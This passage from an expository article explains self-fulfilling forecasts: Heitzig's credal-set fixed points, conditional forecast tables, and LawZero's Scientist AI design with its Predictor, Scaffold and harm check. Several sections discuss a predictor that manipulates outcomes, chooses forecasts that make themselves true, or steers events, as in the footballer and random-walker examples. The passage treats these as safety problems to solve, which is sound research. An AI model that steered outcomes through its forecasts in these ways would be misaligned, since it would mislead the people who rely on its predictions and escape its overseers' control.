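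Hudson tested the method in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. When a single model could learn to influence the choice, its forecasts for the actions as a whole became less accurate, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Competition prevented this and also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. But the theorems assume that all predictors know the true probabilities, and the basic method doesn't strictly reward honesty about actions that nobody takes. The list of actions must also be detailed, because a diner who asks only which restaurant to choose may still let the forecasts affect what they order there. In the founder's case, the list would have to cover how every investor responds and how hard everyone works.

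### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig proposes a different solution, in which forecasts still influence events but the predictor has no choice between forecasts. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Heitzig states that he produced the text with the help of the AI assistant Claude Opus 5 and takes full responsibility for it.

The predictor reports a *credal set* C, which is a set of probabilities, instead of a single number. The reaction function f(C) is the probability of the event if the predictor reports C, so f({p}) is the reaction to a single number p. The empty set ∅ stands for a refusal to answer, and the probability of the event in that case, f(∅), is the *baseline*.

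The obvious requirement is that f(C) belongs to C. But in the founder's case {0.1} and {0.9} both satisfy this, so there is still a choice to make. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always satisfies it too, and says nothing. Heitzig also wants the report to remain correct if a reader narrows it down. Someone who hears "0.1, 0.8 or 0.9" might decide to believe 0.9 and act on it. He therefore defines

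F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C},

which collects the reactions to every report that a reader could get by narrowing C down, including the empty one. The predictor must report a set with F(C) = C. Then no way of narrowing the report can make it wrong, and every probability in it would result from some way of narrowing it.

Enlarging C can only enlarge F(C), since a larger set has more subsets. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that such an operator has a *least fixed point*, a set that satisfies F(C) = C and is contained in every other set that does. To prove this, let K be the intersection of all sets C for which F(C) is contained in C. The set of all probabilities is one such C. Each such C contains K, so F(K) is contained in F(C), and therefore in C. Hence F(K) is contained in K. Applying F again shows that F(F(K)) is contained in F(K), so F(K) is one of the sets whose intersection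 is K. K is therefore contained in F(K), and the two are equal. Any other fixed point is also one of those sets, so it contains K.

The predictor reports this least fixed point, which is never empty because the baseline belongs to F(C) for every C. If neither the report nor a refusal to answer has any effect, the fixed point contains only the ordinary forecast. The proof doesn't require f to be continuous, so it applies even to the strict contrarian.

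### Building the set from below

We can look for the least fixed point by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly. Suppose the strict contrarian prints 1 with probability 0.7 when the display is blank. If the display shows a set, the box takes the midpoint between the lowest and highest numbers and prints 1 if the midpoint is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise.

1. The only subset of the empty set is itself, so the first result is {0.7}.
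2. Reporting 0.7 makes the box print 0, which gives {0, 0.7}.
3. Reporting 0 makes it print 1, which gives {0, 0.7, 1}.
4. Every subset of {0, 0.7, 1} leads to 0, 0.7 or 1, so the process stops.

If the predictor reports {0, 0.7, 1}, the box takes the midpoint 1/2 and prints 0, which is in the set. The strict contrarian therefore has a correct report, even though no single number is correct for it. But the report gives almost no information about what the box will print.

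Sometimes the process never stops. Suppose the baseline is 0.4, the reaction to a single number is f({p}) = 0.45 + 0.5p, and readers react to a larger set as if it contained only its highest number. The process then adds 0.4, 0.65, 0.775, 0.8375 and so on, approaching 0.9 without reaching it. If we report all these numbers, readers react to their upper limit, 0.9, and the probability becomes 0.9, which isn't in the set. Heitzig solves this by allowing only *closed* sets, which contain every number that their members come arbitrarily close to. If f is continuous, the closed set that the process approaches is the least fixed point among closed sets. In this example, that set contains 0.9 as well as the numbers the process adds.

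Such a list is awkward to report, so Heitzig suggests allowing only intervals for yes-or-no events. Applying F then gives the smallest interval that contains the baseline and the reactions to all smaller intervals. He proves a simple result under two conditions:

- The reaction to a single number is continuous and never falls as the number rises.
- The reaction to an interval lies between the lowest and highest reactions to the single numbers in it.

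The report is then the interval between the baseline and the forecast that repeated correction reaches from there. Suppose the founder's baseline is 0.4, and everybody reacts to an interval as they would to its midpoint. With the reaction function Heitzig gives for single numbers, repeated correction goes from 0.4 to 0.31, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.14, and approaches 0.1. The process therefore produces the intervals

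[0.4, 0.4], [0.31, 0.4], [0.23, 0.4], [0.17, 0.4], ...

and the predictor reports [0.1, 0.4].

This report leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, although both are self-consistent. Heitzig offers a variant that finds the smallest fixed point containing the baseline and all the self-consistent numbers. In the founder's case it gives [0.1, 0.9]. He leaves open which version is better.

### What the set costs

The reported interval can be wide even if only one number is self-consistent. Suppose the mild contrarian has a baseline of 0.7 and reacts to the midpoint of an interval. Reporting 0.7 leads to 0.3, and reporting 0.3 leads back to 0.7, so the least fixed point is [0.3, 0.7]. A predictor that could report a single number would report 0.5 and be exactly right. Heitzig's rule can't return 0.5 alone, because the report must contain the baseline. For the strict contrarian, the interval version gives [0, 1].

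A predictor that reports a wide interval also leaves out something it can calculate. If the founder and her investors read [0.1, 0.4] and react to the midpoint, the probability of success becomes about 0.18. The predictor can get this number from f, but it can't announce it, because a forecast of 0.18 would lower the probability to about 0.14.

Readers may not react as the interval theorem requires. In Heitzig's version of the founder's case, ambiguity unsettles people and pulls the outcome towards 0.4, which violates the second condition. If the predictor may report any closed set, the least fixed point is then the interval from 0.10 to about 0.26 plus scattered separate points up to 0.40, which would be hard to explain to a founder.

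A small change in the baseline can change the report a lot. If people react to midpoints, a baseline of 0.79 leads to the report [0.1, 0.79], and a baseline of 0.81 leads to [0.81, 0.9]. Heitzig argues that the report should change abruptly at 0.8, because repeated correction leads to different results on either side of it. But if a predictor always answers, nobody sees what would have happened if it had refused, so nobody can check its estimate of the baseline directly. A small error in that estimate, or a deliberate distortion, could change the report from pessimistic to optimistic. Although the rule removes the choice between fixed points, whoever estimates f or decides what counts as a refusal can still influence the report.

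The predictor also needs to estimate f for a great many reports. With probabilities rounded to two decimal places, there are 5,151 possible intervals and about 2.5 × 10^30 possible sets. When the interval theorem applies, the predictor needs only the baseline and the reactions to single numbers. Rounding outwards guarantees that the process stops, and Heitzig shows that this rounding can keep the answer self-consistent to any chosen precision.

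Heitzig suggests training a network to estimate f and leaving the search for the least fixed point to separate code, similar to the selection by audited code in the Scientist AI design. The network would predict an ordinary probability for each hypothetical report, so a proper scoring rule could grade it, whereas proper rules for sets are hard to find. But the predictor makes only one report at a time and can learn only from the outcome of that report. Heitzig lists how to estimate f for the reports it never makes as an open question.

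## Forecasts conditional on the report, and their use in Scientist AI

To find a self-consistent forecast, or the set that Heitzig proposes, a predictor has to work out how the event depends on the report. It could stop there. Instead of a single forecast, it would give the probability of the event for each report that might appear on the display, which is the reaction function f itself. For the strict contrarian, part of this *conditional forecast* is:

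| If the display is set to | Probability that the box prints 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 |

Every entry is exactly right, which anyone can check by setting the display to the number on the left and running the box. But any entry would be false if announced as the box's probability of printing 1, because announcing 1 makes the box print 0 and announcing 0 makes it print 1. The diagonal argument doesn't apply to the table itself, because the box inverts the number on its display and the table is not on the display.

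Every reaction function, continuous or not, has exactly one such table, so the predictor does not need to find a fixed point or choose among several.

*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes machine-learning tasks in the same way. It writes p\*(x, ŷ) for the probability of the outcome when a case has features x and receives the prediction ŷ. Each prediction is 0 or 1, so the table has only two entries for each case.

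### Setting the report from outside

The table gives the probability of the event if somebody sets the report to p, which can differ from its probability when the predictor happens to report p. Suppose a weather forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain on the half of all days when the barometer is low, and 10% on the others. The forecasts are calibrated and don't affect the weather. It rains on 90% of the days with a forecast of 0.9, so

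P(rain | report = 0.9) = 0.9.

If we instead tape a card with 0.9 over the display every day, it rains on only half the days. The notation *do* marks this second case, in which someone sets the report from outside:

P(rain | do(report = 0.9)) = 0.5.

The reaction function is the second kind of probability. Someone who couldn't see the barometer and used the first kind to look for self-consistent forecasts would find that 0.9 and 0.1 both seem to make themselves true, although the report has no effect. The first kind is also undefined for any report that the predictor is certain not to make. Heitzig points out that the difference between the two kinds matters only if the predictor models the process that generates its own reports.

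### A process that reads the table

Someone still has to choose the number on the display. The table also has to stay hidden from the box, because otherwise it becomes another report. Suppose a new box looks up the table's entry for the number on its display and prints the opposite. If the display shows 0.2 and the entry for 0.2 is 1, the box prints 0. If the predictor changes the entry to 0, the box prints 1. The diagonal argument now applies to each row of the table.

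The predictor could respond with a larger table, which gives the probability of a 1 for every combination of a display and a first table. The larger table is exactly right as long as the box doesn't read it too. If the box does, the predictor needs a still larger one. But even if all the numbers are whole percentages, there are already about 10^202 possible first tables for the larger table to cover.

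If the box can compute the table, it can make an entry wrong even when the table is hidden. It can run the program that produces the table on the box's own text and the current display, then print the opposite of the entry, much as the program D ran a predictor on its own text. Setting the display from outside doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't change the copy of that program inside the box. The process must therefore be unable to read or compute a conditional forecast, just as with a forecast in a sealed envelope.

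### The Scientist AI design

Scientist AI is a proposed AI system from the nonprofit LawZero. A team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the paper that sets out its safety case, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The central component, the *Predictor*, takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. Its training data distinguish established facts, such as measurements and proofs, from records of what people have claimed. Separate code, the *Scaffold*, controls which answers are released.

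The designers want the Predictor to have no goals, and self-fulfilling forecasts threaten this. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup accurately. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a predictor that ignores the effects of its forecasts makes systematic errors, but one that takes them into account may have an incentive to choose forecasts that make themselves true. Their solution is to ask, during training, only how probable an event would be if the predictor output q, for different values of q. These probabilities are the entries of the table.

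### A target that needs no fixed point

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, work this out more formally. Their model includes a variable Q̃(y | x) for the answer the system releases when someone asks for the probability of y given x. Released answers can affect later events but not the data the Predictor learned from. If P₀ is the prior and Dₙ the fixed set of training data, the correct answer to an ordinary query is the posterior probability

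Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

This is a single, well-defined number whenever x and Dₙ together have positive prior probability. Its definition doesn't involve an equation of the form f(p) = p.

For the strict contrarian, the posterior is an average over the rows of the table. If the model gives equal probability to every number the display might show, the posterior is about 1/2. If it gives probability 0.9 to the display showing a number below 1/2, the posterior is 0.9. Either is a reasonable forecast when the predictor has not been given the number the Scaffold will release, but if the Scaffold releases either one, the box prints 0.

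Bengio and colleagues build the statements of their formal language in levels. The lowest level contains ordinary statements, such as "the box will print 1". Each higher level adds statements about the digits of the answers released to queries from the levels below. A released answer can therefore be named only at levels above its query, so no statement can refer by name to its own released answer. In the formal notation, this rules out Ismael's question about whether the predictor's display will show "no", but somebody could still ask in ordinary English about "the next answer the system releases".

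Four requirements govern how the system deals with its own forecasts:

- **Predictions as interventions.** The Predictor, written Q, must learn to answer queries of the form Q(y | x, do(Q̃(a | b) = q)) correctly. If training simulates the effects of released answers, no signal may flow back through Q̃ into Q.
- **The posterior as the target.** The training objective J must be zero for Pₙ and positive for every other predictor.
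- **No explicit signal from consequences.** Neither the objective, nor the update rule, nor the rule for choosing between saved versions may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its released answers cause. This applies to actual, predicted and desired consequences alike.
- **Audited selection.** Explicit, audited criteria must govern every choice the Scaffold makes, including which of several self-consistent answers it releases.

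Under the first requirement, assuming that the system releases q may change the Predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past. This prevents the barometer mistake of treating a hypothetical report as evidence about the conditions that normally lead to it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their formal language does not yet include expressions with *do*, so the formula for the posterior covers only ordinary queries. They leave a rigorous treatment of the table's entries to future work.

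To meet the third requirement, they suggest splitting the objective into two parts. The first fits explanations to the data. The second trains predictions about the future from those explanations, using a stop-gradient to hold the explanations constant so that a prediction about the future can't change the Predictor's beliefs about the past. They have not analysed whether this also satisfies a stricter, mathematical version of the requirement.

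### Choosing what to release

A fixed point appears only when the Scaffold chooses an answer. Bengio and colleagues call a number q consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

This is the equation f(p) = p with the true reaction function f replaced by the Predictor's estimate of it, so a consistent answer can still be wrong if the estimate is wrong.

If no number is consistent, the Scaffold can release the number q with the smallest gap between q and f(q). For the strict contrarian, this is q = 1/2, where the gap is still 1/2. Readers who saw 0.5 would think the box was as unpredictable as a fair coin, although the Predictor's table shows that it will print 0. The Scaffold may instead withhold an answer by releasing the symbol *noprediction*, and Bengio and colleagues list the size of the gap among the criteria it may use. It would avoid the misleading 0.5 if it withheld answers with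 large gaps.

The Scaffold also uses the table to check for harm. It compares the probability of a harmful event H if it releases q with the probability if it releases *noprediction*, and withholds q if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a set threshold. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor's answer is 55%, and releasing it has a 30% chance of leading to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 10%, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by about 1.35.

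Bengio and colleagues define q in two ways, which can give different values whenever the report affects the event. In the comparison, q is the Scaffold's exact or approximate solution to the consistency equation. In the guarded system that their safety theorem covers, q is Q(y | x), the forecast with no report assumed.

### Learning rows that nobody has tried

The table is useful only if its entries are accurate, and Fornasiere and colleagues call ensuring this an open problem. Suppose the Predictor has seen the strict contrarian run many times, but only with displays of 1/2 or more, so the box printed 0 every time. These data fit a box that always prints 0 as well as they fit the strict contrarian. If the Predictor concludes that the box always prints 0, an answer of 0 looks consistent, but the box prints 1 when the Scaffold releases that answer.

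Bengio and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is for engineers to set up toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and add the results to the data. The second is to require the model to explain every future event by a causal mechanism that it already uses for some past event. The Predictor would then, for instance, apply what it has learned about how investors react to news when predicting how they will react to its own forecasts.

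Toy situations may be misleading, however. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what a sample can reveal about a population when both react to predictions. In the worst case it considers, the sample makes the predictions true and the population makes them false. If trial users always made the forecast true, every number would look consistent. If the general public then behaved like the mild contrarian, releasing 0.9 would lead to a frequency of 0.1. Rodemann and colleagues prove bounds on the resulting errors and find a trade-off between changing the world with predictions and learning from it.

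Bengio and colleagues let engineers add the observed effects of released answers to the training data for a later run, but not for the current one. Over several runs this resembles repeated correction, except that the system doesn't simply announce the last observed frequency. If releasing 0.9 to the mild contrarian leads to a frequency of 0.1, the Predictor learns that the entry for 0.9 is 0.1. Once the Predictor has learned enough of the table, the Scaffold can release 0.5, and the forecasts stop oscillating.

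### Who chooses between correct answers

One objection is that the design only moves the choice between self-consistent forecasts from the Predictor into the code. Bengio and colleagues intend this, because they want any agency in the system to be in code that people can inspect. They also argue that the effects of its forecasts give the Predictor no reason to pursue hidden goals.

The written criteria may still allow very different forecasts. The founder's startup has self-consistent forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, all with a gap of zero. The training objective and calibration on past data can't distinguish between these forecasts, because both measure the Predictor, which is the same whichever number the Scaffold releases. Of the criteria that Bengio and colleagues suggest, the estimate of harm is the most likely to break the tie. The Scaffold might release 0.1 if the harmful event is investors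 losing a lot of money, since that forecast keeps them away, but it would release 0.9 if the harmful event is the startup failing and its staff losing their jobs.

An example that Bengio and colleagues use for another purpose shows how such choices can add up. A walker on a line moves one place right or left at each step. The probability of a step to the right equals the announced forecast, but is limited to between 1/4 and 3/4. (The printed formula gives the opposite probability, but the rest of the example requires this one.) Every forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is then self-consistent. Announcing 3/4 every time moves the walker an average of half a place to the right per step, or 100 places in about 200 steps, and every forecast is correct.

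Bengio and colleagues use the walker to explain what they call *consequence-invariance*. Roughly, a predictor is consequence-invariant if its forecasts stay the same under any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. If left and right are interchangeable in the prior, an invariant predictor that pushes the walker towards place 100 from one side must push it equally hard towards place −100 from the other. It therefore can't steer the walker to place 100 from every starting place, though it could still steer it to place 0, its own mirror image. The exact posterior is invariant, but a partly trained Predictor may not be, because its errors can be lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore require invariance only of the training process.

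The Scaffold doesn't have to treat left and right alike. If the harmful event is that the walker reaches place −100, a Scaffold that breaks ties by predicted harm will announce 3/4 whenever that lowers the risk. Such a Scaffold steers the walker, though by a rule that anyone can read. Bengio and colleagues admit that specifying harm well enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that H doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the Guardrail (the harm check) and their analysis. That reply is weaker if H also decides between self-consistent forecasts, because H then influences outcomes even when no answer is dangerous enough to withhold.

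Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing an answer without regard to its consequences, for example by picking the one that commits to the least about the future. Heitzig's least fixed point is a precise rule of this kind, but as he notes, it produces a set, whereas a Scaffold releases a single output.

### Forecasts for a world without the forecast

Another way to stop a predictor from exploiting its influence is to ask how likely the event would be if nobody read the answer. Heitzig objects that anyone who reads the answer knows this assumption is false, so the forecast describes a situation the reader is not in. In the founder's case, the probability of success is 0.4 if nobody reads the forecast, but announcing that figure lowers it to about 0.31.

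The objection is correct about that question, but it doesn't apply to the full table, which has a separate entry for every possible answer. Bengio and colleagues answer the objection directly, since their consistency equation uses the probability of the event given that the system releases q. Heitzig considers their approach close to his own in this respect. The probability with no forecast is still useful as the baseline for the harm check.

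A related objection is that a predictor will be less accurate if it leaves itself out of its model, as a navigation service would be if it ignored the drivers who follow its advice. In the 2026 paper, released forecasts are variables in the model and the Predictor must learn their effects, which answers the objection for those forecasts. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that whether it can learn these effects accurately is an open problem.

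The paper doesn't fully solve the problem of a process that reads the table. When the Scaffold checks an answer for harm, it sets the answer to that one query and leaves the rule for all other queries unchanged. A user could therefore ask what the box would print if its display showed 0.2, and pass the answer on to the box. A box could also run its own copy of the Predictor, and setting the released answer wouldn't affect that copy. Bengio and colleagues state their safety guarantee for a single Predictor and leave systems of interacting Predictors to future work.
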